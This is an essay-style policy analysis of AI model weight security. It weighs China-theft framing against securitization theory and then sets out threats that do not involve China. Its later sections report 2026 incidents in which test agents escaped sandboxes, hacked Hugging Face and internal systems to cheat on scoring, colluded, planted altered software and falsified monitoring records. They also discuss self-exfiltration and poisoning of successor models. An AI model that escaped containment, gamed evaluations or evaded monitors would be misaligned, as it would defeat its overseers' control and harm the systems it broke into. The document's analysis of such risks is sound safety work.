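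In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that a country that started on security too late would find itself on the verge of superintelligence but still years from adequate security. It would then have to press ahead and let China steal the result, or stop and risk losing its lead. He also expected the government to impose strict security eventually anyway, and thought a sudden crackdown would slow research far more than a gradual tightening.

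Persuading legislators quickly helps only if they fund the security measures that take a long time to put in place. If they pass a law that only produces a guidance document or penalizes thieves, they may lose interest before anyone has designed a chip or started construction. RAND advises organizations in a hurry to identify the measures at higher security levels that cannot be rushed and to start them alongside the basic ones. Advocates who argue from urgency should ask Congress for those measures in particular.

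### Allies with different fears

Leading with China may also win over defense-minded legislators who would not act on the risk of losing control of AI. Arnold thought it would make the cost of security easier to accept too, because the government could present its spending as an investment in leading AI companies rather than a burden on them.

The threat of theft can also support the case for broader regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring companies to get a regulator's approval before they train or sell the most capable models, much as aircraft makers need approval for a new type of plane. It argues that this could work partly because national security requires protection against theft throughout development. A model can be stolen before its release, so inspecting only finished products would be too late. A legislator who accepts this argument also accepts government involvement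 during training, which many safety advocates want for other reasons.

This case assumes that legislators would ignore the danger that advocates fear most. An advocate who met Republican congressional staff in 2025 found that they were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks from AI and were mostly waiting to hear the Trump administration's position. An advocate who talks to such staff only about China gives up an argument about catastrophic risk that might have worked.

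Supporters can point to US export controls on advanced AI chips as an example of such an alliance. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to an essay by Zilan Qian, describes three groups behind the controls. Safety researchers want fewer people to have the means to build dangerous AI, China hawks want to hold back an adversary, and protectionists want to protect American business. The three groups have supported the same policy without settling which of them is right about China.

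But the alliance has drawbacks, and two of them would also apply to weight security. Qian complained that American researchers told Chinese colleagues about their work on export controls and assumed they would approve, since everyone has an interest in preventing catastrophe. The reply agrees that this was foolish. Whatever the controls do for safety, they determine who gets the chips, and people in a country denied them can hardly be expected to help. Researchers who work with hawks on a shared policy for long enough can also forget how it looks to people in China.

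The partners also disagree over details. The reply suggests blocking all chip sales to China while giving Chinese companies broad access to computing power over the internet, with monitoring for dangerous uses. That might satisfy someone who worries about catastrophe, but a hawk who wants China to fall behind has little reason to agree. On weight security, they might disagree about Chinese models. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that anyone can download most known frontier Chinese models. A safety advocate who fears dangerous models in anyone's hands would want China to guard its most dangerous ones too, and might even want to help, but a legislator who joined the cause to keep secrets from Beijing probably would not.

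Some advocates try to avoid this by using the China argument only for narrow measures. For instance, they would defend location-verifying chips only as a way to enforce existing export rules. Partners have less to fight about later when a policy depends less on a general view of China.

### A safety lead that thieves cannot erase

Some advocates, such as Aschenbrenner, want a leading developer to use its lead to take more time for safety work. For them, Chinese theft is a safety problem because it would eliminate the lead and, with it, that extra time.

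The argument works only if the leader spends the extra time on safety. *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* says that if making superintelligence safe takes a modest but real expense, American companies may be more likely than Chinese ones to pay it. Safety advocates may also have more influence over American companies and the US government. Both are guesses about how people will behave under great pressure. A company that uses its protected lead to build the next model sooner has gained nothing for safety. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* also points out that companies have more reason to race for a lead that nobody can steal.

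The leader would also have to protect its methods, which no cap on data can do. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, keeping those methods from a leading state could require isolated facilities and restrictions on how researchers travel, communicate and work from home. An advocate who argues for protecting the lead is therefore asking for much more than secure weights.

### Is it manipulative?

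*Careless talk on US-China AI competition* began as an email to the Center for AI Safety about its August 15, 2023 newsletter. The writer objected to ways of discussing the rivalry that mislead "by hiding certain truths or emphasising others" and that encourage people to think in terms of conflict. This objection can apply even to an advocate who says only true things.

The charge of insincerity is weak against advocates who rank Chinese theft among the gravest dangers of AI, because their emphasis matches their belief. Advocates who privately think the threat is trivial have no good answer to the charge, since they cannot sincerely argue that the threat is real. The charge is harder to judge when advocates believe the threat is real but are much more afraid of losing control of AI.

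People in politics routinely appeal to their audience's concerns rather than their own. A health charity may tell a finance minister that a tobacco tax will raise money, although the charity cares about lung cancer. This does not wrong the minister, because the tax will raise money and everyone knows what the charity is for. A Senate staffer may not know what an AI safety group is for, so the group has to make its aims just as clear. It could do so in one sentence: "We would want this security even if China were no threat, because we also worry about AI systems that nobody can control."

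An advocate who tells the staffer about their fear of runaway AI can lose only support that rested on a misunderstanding. How much this disclosure matters depends on what the advocate is asking for. A cap on outgoing data helps against both Chinese hackers and runaway AI, so the staffer gets what was promised whichever danger the advocate fears more. But a faster American program could make loss of control more likely, so an advocate who asked for one without mentioning that fear would be misleading the staffer on the point that mattered most.

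## The case against: what securitization theory says about national threats

Critics who draw on securitization theory argue that an advocate can do harm even by speaking honestly to a Senate staffer about Chinese theft. They worry about what officials feel entitled to do once they accept that a foreign enemy threatens the nation's survival. Officials who secure AI models because of China may start to treat everything about AI as a contest with China, and then refuse to cooperate against dangers that threaten both countries.

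### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security*. They argued that a danger, however deadly, becomes a security issue only when someone presents it as a threat to survival and others accept that. Suppose a country builds a coal plant near its border, and the smoke kills ten of its neighbor's citizens every year. Hardly anyone would expect the neighbor to bomb the plant. If the country instead fired a missile that killed only five people, many would expect the neighbor to bomb the launch site.

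The process starts with a securitizing actor, someone with enough authority for others to listen. The actor declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object, which could be a nation, a religion or humanity. The actor also calls for exceptional measures that people would normally reject, such as secrecy, detention without trial or war. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor has securitized the issue. If the audience rejects it, the actor has made only a "securitizing move".

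Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, quoted on the academic website E-International Relations, compare declaring something a security threat to betting, promising or naming a ship. Saying the words changes what people may or must do afterward. The declaration can have this effect whether the threat is real or imaginary, so an advocate cannot rebut the theory by proving that China steals. According to Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, Wæver's general advice was "less security, more politics".

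The theory is vaguest about the audience. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) complain that it offers no clear way to tell when an audience has accepted a claim. They also point out that different audiences provide different kinds of support. Tony Blair won Parliament's formal approval for invading Iraq in 2003 without winning over the British public. Advocates of securing model weights similarly need votes in Congress but may not need the public to care.

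### Threats to humanity

Buzan and Wæver later added macrosecuritization, in which the thing under threat is larger than a state. Vuori lists four candidates that scholars have proposed: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. A macrosecuritization can unite the world or, as in the Cold War, divide it into camps.

States usually make better referent objects (the things said to need protection) than humanity does. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Waever, 2009) gives two reasons. States can easily present one another as threats, and it is hard to find an audience for claims about the whole world. Advocates who lead with China have found roughly the same in Washington.

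Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, studied what happens when claims about threats to a nation compete with claims about threats to all humanity. He looked at ten attempts to present something as a threat to humanity. Those concerning nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole succeeded at least partly. The other six concerned international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI. His dissertation abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, lists three cases he examined closely: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

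Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as states doing too little to reduce or neutralize a threat to humanity's existence after someone with a legitimate claim to speak has warned of it and proposed extraordinary action that offers hope of survival. He found that the great powers could agree on action when they saw the threat as one to humanity. When each thought mainly of its own survival, "fear of 'the Other'" outweighed fear of the common danger.

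He named three conditions that determine which way of thinking prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence domestic groups have, and what political leaders believe about threats. Advocates can hope to affect the last two.

### The failure to control atomic energy

After the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, and some called for a world government. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. He began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." Lewis-Jones's *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* uses this line as an epigraph.

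Baruch's speech had everything macrosecuritization requires. He said humanity was in danger and proposed an extraordinary remedy. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect the rest. No great power could veto the punishment of a country that cheated.

The talks stalled over whether disarmament or controls should come first. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working, so Moscow would have had to stop its own program and admit inspectors while its rival was still armed. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the American weapons destroyed before it accepted controls. Washington would then have had to disarm without knowing whether Moscow was secretly building a bomb. The UN's atomic commission endorsed the American plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union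 and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Sears sees this as a case of national fears prevailing over a shared one. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a 2026 study that builds on his work, describes President Truman as only half persuaded by the idea of international control, while Stalin seems never to have considered it. Most of the scientists who wanted international control also began campaigning late, after the wartime bomb project had ended and they had lost much of their access to the people in charge.

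Theft also played a part. In February 1946, four months before Baruch's speech, the press revealed that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had been after atomic secrets. That August, Truman signed a law that kept atomic research secret even from Britain, America's partner in building the bomb. By then Soviet spies already had the design that the first Soviet bomb would closely follow. Advocates of securing weights can take this as proof that security must come before the theft. A critic can answer that the spy scandal made Americans less willing to share control just as their government was proposing it. Both may be right, but the dispute over who should disarm first would have been hard to settle even without spies.

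### The critique of Aschenbrenner

In 2024 a critic within the effective altruism movement applied Sears's work to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay series and six of "humanity". Of the series' seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to AGI's danger to humanity, while three described an "existential race" with China. The critic concluded that Aschenbrenner had presented the United States as the thing to protect and China as the threat, when he might have presented AI itself as the threat.

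Word counts are crude evidence of this, because a writer can discuss losing control of AI for pages without using the word "humanity". Aschenbrenner does worry about misaligned AI. But his statement about what kept him awake at night is better evidence, because he named the theft of an automated AI researcher by "China, or another adversary".

The critic mainly objected that such writing can help cause the race it describes. If officials believe that national survival depends on leading in AI, they will hurry even if no rival is close. The United States kept building the atomic bomb after the German program had failed, and during the Cold War it feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's hope that a protected lead would allow time for safety work. He needs the government to feel threatened enough to create the lead and then calm enough to use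 it for that work. The critic also complained that Aschenbrenner had dismissed a pause in AI development almost without argument.

The critic thought that AI safety researchers could still influence which framing prevailed. Scientists had helped persuade governments to act on the ozone hole, and those who warned of nuclear winter had some success. The AI safety community had more money than the atomic scientists of the 1940s, and people close to it already held posts at RAND, in the American government's AI safety institute and in the British civil service. But by the critic's own account, supporters of the national framing completely outmaneuvered the atomic scientists, even though they too had eminent members.

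The critique describes limits on the spread of weights and better cybersecurity as useful measures that governments could adopt through normal politics. Both sides therefore want weights secured, but they disagree about how advocates should argue for it.

### Applying the theory to a weight-security campaign

| Element of the theory | Campaign about Chinese theft | Campaign about uncontrolled AI |
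|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | Safety groups and defense experts | Safety groups and scientists, perhaps from several countries |
| Threat | The Chinese state | A dangerous model, whoever is running it |
| Referent object | The United States or the "free world" | Humanity |
| Audience | Congress and security officials | Congress at first, then other governments |
| Measures | Isolated data centers, staff clearances, secrecy toward China | Isolated data centers, staff vetting, security standards that other countries can copy |

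A campaign about Chinese theft and one about uncontrolled AI might produce the same guards and the same cap on outgoing data, but their audiences would ask for different things next. A legislator who sees the Chinese state as the threat can reasonably ask why Chinese citizens work on frontier models, or why American researchers publish safety findings that Chinese developers can use. The legislator may also want the American program to go faster. None of these demands follows from a fear of uncontrolled AI, and a faster program could make that danger worse.

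Advocates who warn about uncontrolled AI have a harder job, because they have to persuade Congress that a machine could be the enemy. They also eventually need other governments to act, since a dangerous model in Beijing would worry them as much as one in California. But Congress could order American weights secured without any other government's agreement, so the difficulty of persuading other governments is a weak excuse for leaving the threat to humanity out of the argument.

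### Did national framing cause the failures?

Ten cases cannot show that nationalist language caused treaties to fail, because rivalry between great powers could have produced both. Sears's own theory allows for this, since one of his three conditions is the stability of the balance of power, which no advocate controls. If that condition was the main reason the Baruch plan failed in 1946, a better speech would not have saved it.

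The reasoning can also be circular. A historian who sees states fail to cooperate may infer that a national framing had prevailed, then cite that framing as the reason they failed. To avoid this, the historian would have to establish which framing prevailed from evidence that predates the outcome. That is difficult because the theory is so vague about what counts as an audience's acceptance.

Other scholars explain the same failures with less emphasis on language. Rabitz, a political scientist in Lithuania, argues that states struggle to regulate any new technology because its effects are uncertain and some states have far more of it than others. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue that policymakers tend to treat threats like nuclear weapons as permanent because the world is organized around states. The 2026 study of the bomb stresses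 timing, arguing that people disagreed about the danger while the technology was new, and that by the time they agreed, too much depended on it.

The successes also complicate the critics' case. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that states gave up their biological weapons programs for reasons of national security before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States ended its program to reduce the risk that its adversaries would acquire such weapons, which made the whole world safer. National self-interest seems to have helped make the treaty possible.

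The Biological Weapons Convention may not have been a success. Belfield (2023), in the tribute *Nathan Sears*, objected that the Soviet Union cheated on it and launched the largest biological weapons program in history. He suggested the control of anti-ballistic missiles as a better example of cooperation between great powers. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit those defenses in 1972 largely because each wanted its own nuclear deterrent to keep working, so national interest played a large part in this example too.

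Sears's study still gives advocates a reason for caution, because governments that think mostly about beating each other have a poor record of dealing with common dangers, whatever the cause. But the record does not show that advocates make a treaty less likely by talking about China instead of humanity.

### Were officials already thinking this way?

One reader of the 2024 critique replied that military and economic incentives could do at least as much as rhetoric to turn AI into a national security issue. Securitization scholars have debated a similar point. According to Balzacq and colleagues, the theory's founders sometimes wrote as if talk of security were powerful in itself, but few scholars would now ignore the context in which it occurs.

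Facts and framing can also work together. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) describes how Chinese and American economic pressure allowed the European Commission to present industrial policy as a security matter, and how member states that favored free markets then accepted interventions they had long opposed.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer some evidence on how American officials were already talking about AI. They collected 25 documents and statements from US government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and the press. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. They found two ways of talking about AI in government: naming an enemy and calling for urgent, exceptional action, or describing risks that officials should manage through precautions and rules.

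The contrast is sharpest between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The commission's report referred to China 696 times. About 11% of its tagged passages concerned militarization and 3% regulation, compared with under 2% and 20% in Biden's order. Most of the technical organizations spoke of a danger to humanity, and the study singles out Aschenbrenner as an exception.

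The commission's report came out five years before *Situational Awareness*, so advocates who led with China in 2024 were using a framing the government had already adopted. They deserve less blame for it than the critique suggests, though they may also have had less influence than they hoped. But the government also framed AI differently in Biden's order, which makes it harder for advocates to claim they had no choice.

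The study can't settle how much influence advocates had. The researchers chose the 25 texts themselves, and counting codes shows how a document describes AI but not who persuaded its writers or what policies followed. Most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but the sample was too small to be sure that the president made the difference.

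They also discuss weight security directly, and they are less hostile to the China-theft argument than the critique is. They write that if Washington made companies protect their weights from China, this might also keep dangerous models away from terrorists and slow the spread of the most advanced AI. They think a security policy's effects depend less on whom its supporters say it protects than on how those supporters describe the threat and which measures they choose. They still prefer the language of risk because they expect it to make international agreement easier.

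### Would a common framing work better?

Appeals to humanity might also fail because governments mean different things by safety. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for such differences in official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They recorded which terms appeared together within a sliding 15-word window and scored each pair on a scale where zero means the terms appear together no more often than chance, and one means they always do.

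"Safety" was most closely linked to "health" in the European texts, with a score of 0.52, and to "robustness" in the American texts, at 0.38. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely linked to "stability", at 0.24. Guo and Zhang concluded that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name. Europe certifies a product, the United States tries to make a system reliable, and China protects social order.

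The American result is weaker than it looks, because "robustness" and "reliability" apparently occur only once each in the processed texts. Each word appears in exactly 15 of the American windows, which is how many would contain a single occurrence if the window moves one word at a time. The evidence for the European link is much stronger, with "health" in 975 windows, and the Chinese link falls in between, with "stability" in 135. Guo and Zhang also acknowledge that policy texts may not match what officials do, and they did not study advocacy or the theft of weights.

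If they are even partly right, China and the United States could sign a statement about protecting humanity from unsafe AI with different ideas of what they were promising. But a government can support a rule without sharing the reasons behind it. Vuori searched Chinese leaders' speeches, military doctrine and protest movements for the argument that nuclear weapons physically threaten humanity or its civilization. He did not find it, although China calls for abolishing nuclear weapons on other grounds.

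Vuori's book also contains a warning that global framings can be harmful. Beijing used to describe unrest in the region of Xinjiang as separatism and counterrevolution. After the attacks of September 2001, it adopted the language of the global war on terror and called the unrest terrorism. In the past decade, its campaign there grew to include internment camps. A government can use a threat to the whole world as an excuse for repression at home, just as it can use a foreign enemy. Advocates who spoke of a threat to humanity instead of a threat from China would still have to watch what governments do in the name of protecting humanity.

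### When is a security rule exceptional?

Securitization theory is about exceptional measures, but much of what weight security requires is ordinary. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that Biden's order made AI developers report on how they train and test their largest models, and that drug companies and aircraft makers already face similar duties. But they think a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain level of capability. Of the measures on RAND's scale, multifactor authentication would clearly be normal politics if a law required it. SL5 is closer to the exceptional end, particularly if it comes with security clearances and government control of data centers.

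Ordinary rules can have exceptional effects. Balzacq and colleagues describe research on airport waiting zones for migrants, which governments created through mundane laws. They take this as evidence that scholars can't identify securitization just by looking for emergency powers. Officials may carry out a security policy through hiring rules and databases long after the speeches that justified it.

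The time it takes to build SL5 adds to this risk. Farrand, in *Promising security, delivering dependency*, found that the European Union presented its access to semiconductors as an urgent matter of survival, although factories take years to build. Similarly, if a campaign for weight security relies on fear of China to fund five years of construction, it has to sustain that fear for five years, while other people, including those who want fewer rules, can use it too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians and AI companies already cite competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI.

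An advocate can limit the damage by wording the law so that it doesn't single out a nationality. A cap on how much data may leave a frontier developer's servers applies to every thief and doesn't affect hiring, even if its sponsor cited only China. But barring Chinese citizens from working with the weights turns the sponsor's framing into an employment policy, which will probably stay in force after people forget the original argument.

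## The case for weight security that does not depend on China

Advocates have several reasons unrelated to China for wanting weights secured. Criminals could remove the safeguards from a stolen model, employees could sell or alter a model, and a model could copy itself out of the data center. Governments that agreed to pause AI development would also need to know where the existing models were. The evidence for these dangers varies widely, and a defense against one may not work against another.

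### Criminals, terrorists and open models

According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would help. But a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so they protect the public only while nobody else has a copy.

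A novice who wants a weapon probably could not steal a frontier model. The greater danger is that a skilled criminal group steals one and posts it online, where the novice could download it and run it on rented hardware. Security therefore has to stop the best criminals rather than the typical terrorist. On RAND's scale, that requires SL3, the level meant to withstand crime syndicates.

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the internet security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026) doubts that guarding closed models achieves much against criminals. Rescorla argues that nobody can practically stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, because they can already use open models, whose weights anyone may download. The strongest open models are Chinese, and Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models have historically lagged the best American ones by about six months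 to a year. By that estimate, keeping a closed model from criminals denies them its abilities for about a year at most. Software companies could use that time to fix flaws the model can find, but the delay shrinks as open models catch up.

The same objection weakens the China-theft argument. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes a new Chinese model that can compete with the latest models from leading American developers. A country that can train such a model has less to gain from stealing one. The objection is much weaker when the concern is that insiders will alter a model or that a model will escape, because those dangers come from what that particular model does, no matter how many others are as capable.

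### Other states, rival companies and insiders

Many governments besides China's have good hackers, and some might gain more than China would from stealing a model. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A country with a strong intelligence service but few chips cannot train a frontier model, so theft may be its only way to get a model better than those it can download.

A rival American company has less use for stolen weights, because it could hardly sell access to a competitor's model without the competitor noticing. It would probably prefer the research methods, which engineers take with them when they change jobs. Competition between companies is therefore a better reason to protect methods than to protect weights.

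The evidence about insiders is stronger. The Linwei Ding case is no longer evidence of spying for Beijing, but it is still a good reason to limit what any one employee can copy, whatever their nationality.

Senior insiders are a different problem because they may not need to steal anything. An executive could have a model retrained to give officials slanted advice, or to obey the executive over everyone else. Rescorla notes that anyone who uses a model has to trust its provider, and that a malicious provider could supply false or dangerous answers. This does not show that any executive has done so, but the opportunity grows as governments and companies rely on models for more of their work.

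Ordinary security may not restrain a developer's executives, since the security team reports to them. The developer could require two people to approve every change to a model's weights, and keep the records where executives cannot erase them. It could also let an outside auditor check that the model in use is the one that passed its safety tests. The auditor would not need to take a copy, because they could compare the two models' digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the whole file, and it changes if anyone alters even one weight. Matching fingerprints would show that nobody had altered the model since the tests, though not that its original training was honest.

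### Models that break out of their tests

A misaligned AI system might copy its own weights to servers outside its developer's control. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the ways an AI system could cause disaster while hiding its aims. A developer can shut down or retrain the copies it holds, but not one running elsewhere.

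This was a hypothetical danger in 2024, and nobody has since reported a frontier model doing it in earnest. But in 2026, models took some of the steps it would require.

That July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It had turned off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability and ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents were not supposed to have access to the open internet, but some exploited a flaw in a service that supplied them with software, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

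METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) had first reported that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how OpenAI would score them, so they could cheat without being disqualified.

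Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems.

Other developers had smaller incidents. In July and August, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed that Claude models had intruded into real outside systems three times, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The cause was a mistake in the settings that should have isolated the tests. Anthropic's September assessment covered four such incidents. Meta also disclosed that a model had reached a real organization during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

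On September 20, an OpenAI agent that should have been working from a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network filter. The company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

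These incidents were breakouts, and advocates would be wrong to call them thefts of weights. The agents in July were trying to pass a test. To copy itself out, a model would also have to reach the stored weights, send terabytes of data past any limits the developer had set, and find hardware to run on.

The July incident is still useful evidence about which defenses would work. An intruder with administrator access may be able to switch off a software limit on outgoing data, which strengthens the case for building the limit into hardware. Monitoring may also fail if it relies on an agent's own record of its actions. METR found falsified commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although all the falsification it found was small-scale.

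Even a hardware cap only slows theft, so it is of little use if a company takes longer to notice an intruder than the intruder needs to send out the weights. According to OpenAI, other agents had already found a way onto the internet in May. Those in the July incident got online on July 8, and the company began to contain them on July 20. At a limit of one megabyte per second, twelve days is just long enough to send out a terabyte. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because a steady stream at the maximum rate would have been easier to notice than what the agents actually did.

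### Sabotage of training

An attacker might want to damage a model rather than copy it. Rescorla describes how someone who supplies training data could contaminate it so that the model performs worse or acquires dangerous abilities. The attacker could be a foreign agency, an employee with a grudge or an activist. Balesni and colleagues add that a model working inside a company might poison its successor's training data.

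The agents at OpenAI planted altered software in an internal store under the name of a trusted program, so that other test systems might run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any of them ran it. The target was a testing tool, but an attack on a model in training would use much the same method.

Most defenses against weight theft do not prevent an attacker from tampering with a model. A cap on outgoing data, for example, does not block what an attacker sends in. To guard against tampering, developers would have to record where their training data and software came from, check that nobody has changed them, and keep earlier versions of the model to go back to. Encryption offers limited protection because the training process must be able to change the weights, so anyone who controls that process can change them too.

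### Custody during a pause

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI see weight security as part of being able to stop AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work, and they expect the world will eventually need to use it. They list the security of weights and research methods, alongside control over AI chips, among the problems they think researchers must solve for a short-term pause.

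Weight security matters to a pause because training a frontier model takes an enormous data center, which is hard to hide, while running a finished model can be done in a much smaller one. Inspectors could confirm that every large data center had stopped training and still miss a thief running a stolen model in a smaller one. Governments that had kept their promises might then suspect each other of cheating.

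A developer would first have to know which model weights it holds. OpenAI reported that by July 23 it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the Hugging Face attack and locked down their weights. On July 29 it shut down another saved version from the same family, which it had since identified. A foreign inspector would have a harder job finding every version than a company searching its own systems, and OpenAI overlooked one for six days.

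Developers could give inspectors a list of their models with a fingerprint of each. An inspector could return months later and confirm that a model in storage was the same one. But a fingerprint cannot prove that no other copy exists, so the developer would need strict control of its copies from the day it trained the model. If strict control began only when a treaty was signed, some copies might already be outside the developer's control.

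This reason fits least well with the China-theft argument. Under a joint pause, Americans would want Chinese developers to guard their weights as carefully as American developers do, and some of the inspectors in American data centers might be Chinese.

Some plans for slowing AI down call for weaker security. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, favor deterrence by sabotage, and anyone who wants that has good reason to stop short of SL5. Barnett and Scher worry that this kind of deterrence might not be stable, because it is hard to predict how well states will be able to see what their rivals are doing.

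### What each threat demands

The table compares some common controls. Its entries are judgments based on how each control works. A well-designed security program aimed at China could avoid every gap in the last column.

| Control | Against a foreign state | Against an insider | Against the model itself | Likely gap if China is the only concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cap on outgoing data | Slows theft over the network | Does not stop someone carrying out a drive | Slows self-copying | May cover the main weight store but not research systems |
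| Barring Chinese nationals | Closes one way of recruiting a spy | Leaves everyone else's access unchanged | No effect | Ignores spies and thieves of other nationalities |
| Vetting staff and letting few of them reach the weights | Leaves fewer people to recruit | Strong | No effect | May exempt executives |
| Two people approving every change to the weights | Hinders sabotage | Strong unless the two collude | Helps if both are human | Easy to omit, because nothing leaves the building |
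| Sealed test environments | Little effect | Little effect | Strong while the seal holds | Easy to omit, because no outsider is involved |
| Monitoring what models do | Helps if the intruder uses a model | Helps if the insider uses a model | Strong unless the model can falsify the records | May watch customers but not internal tests |
| Complete list of copies | Shows what needs guarding | Makes an extra copy on company systems easier to spot | The same | Easy to omit, though a pause would depend on it |

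Screening employees by nationality would have kept Ding out of Google, but it leaves most of the problem in place. Suppose 1,000 employees at a developer can copy the weights, and 150 of them are Chinese nationals. Barring those 150 leaves 850 who can still copy the weights, including anyone Russia or a criminal group has bribed. If the developer instead lets all 1,000 use the weights only through software that prevents copying, almost nobody can take them, and the developer keeps the 150 Chinese employees.

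Gekker and colleagues recommend something closer to the second approach. Their priorities include vetting designed for staff with access to sensitive AI capabilities, and hardware that protects the weights even while a model is running. Their experts ranked research into AI systems that attack their own hosts as the fifth most cost-effective priority.

No staff screening would have prevented the July incident. Chatham House notes that the model that broke out ran on American chips in an American data center for an American company, and argues that governments have focused on who may have AI and neglected what AI systems do. That is a fair criticism of a policy aimed only at Chinese theft, but some security measures, such as the cap on outgoing data, address both who has AI and what it does.

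### Are the highest levels worth the cost?

A skeptical executive might accept all of this and still refuse to pay for SL5. If foreign states are excluded, the strongest human attackers on RAND's scale are crime syndicates and employees. SL3 is meant to handle both, so SL5's isolated buildings and custom chips may look excessive.

One answer is that RAND's categories assume skilled labor is scarce. RAND defines an SL5 attack as the work of about 1,000 specialists over several years. OpenAI's agents outnumbered them, although the agents worked for days and did not plan to take any weights. Few of the agents may have matched a human specialist, but a developer can start thousands more within hours. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI warned companies to stop assuming that the limits of human attention and coordination will constrain an attack. It also expected outside attackers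 to use groups of agents deliberately. If it is right, a crime syndicate may soon be able to mount attacks that RAND attributed only to states, and a developer that built only for SL3 would have to rebuild its defenses.

OpenAI has also shown that a company will spend heavily on security and delay its research even when the reason is not a foreign enemy. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training and says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes offline training environments that OpenAI's strongest models then tried to break out of. The models found new paths to the internet and ways out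 of hardened virtual machines, which gave OpenAI a chance to fix these weaknesses before it resumed frontier training.

However, OpenAI did most of this after an embarrassing failure, and it spent the money on containment and monitoring rather than on all of SL5. Some SL5 measures make sense mainly against a state, such as defenses against spies who have spent decades gaining access to suppliers. Fear of a misaligned model gives a developer little reason to buy those measures. Gekker and colleagues propose public investment in security that companies cannot justify commercially, but a government would want to know what it was paying for.

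The arguments that leave out China therefore support SL3, strict containment of models, and a hardware cap more firmly than they did before July 2026. They give weaker support to the most expensive parts of SL5. An advocate who wants those parts has to discuss states, but can avoid singling out China by referring to "the most capable states", which is how RAND defines SL5.

### Secrecy and the concentration of power

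Strong security can also make it harder for outsiders to find out what a developer is doing. The investigation of the July incident depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI set the dates that METR's team could examine and could remove any non-public information from the published findings, except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigation excluded the earlier episodes in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The team had initially planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits.

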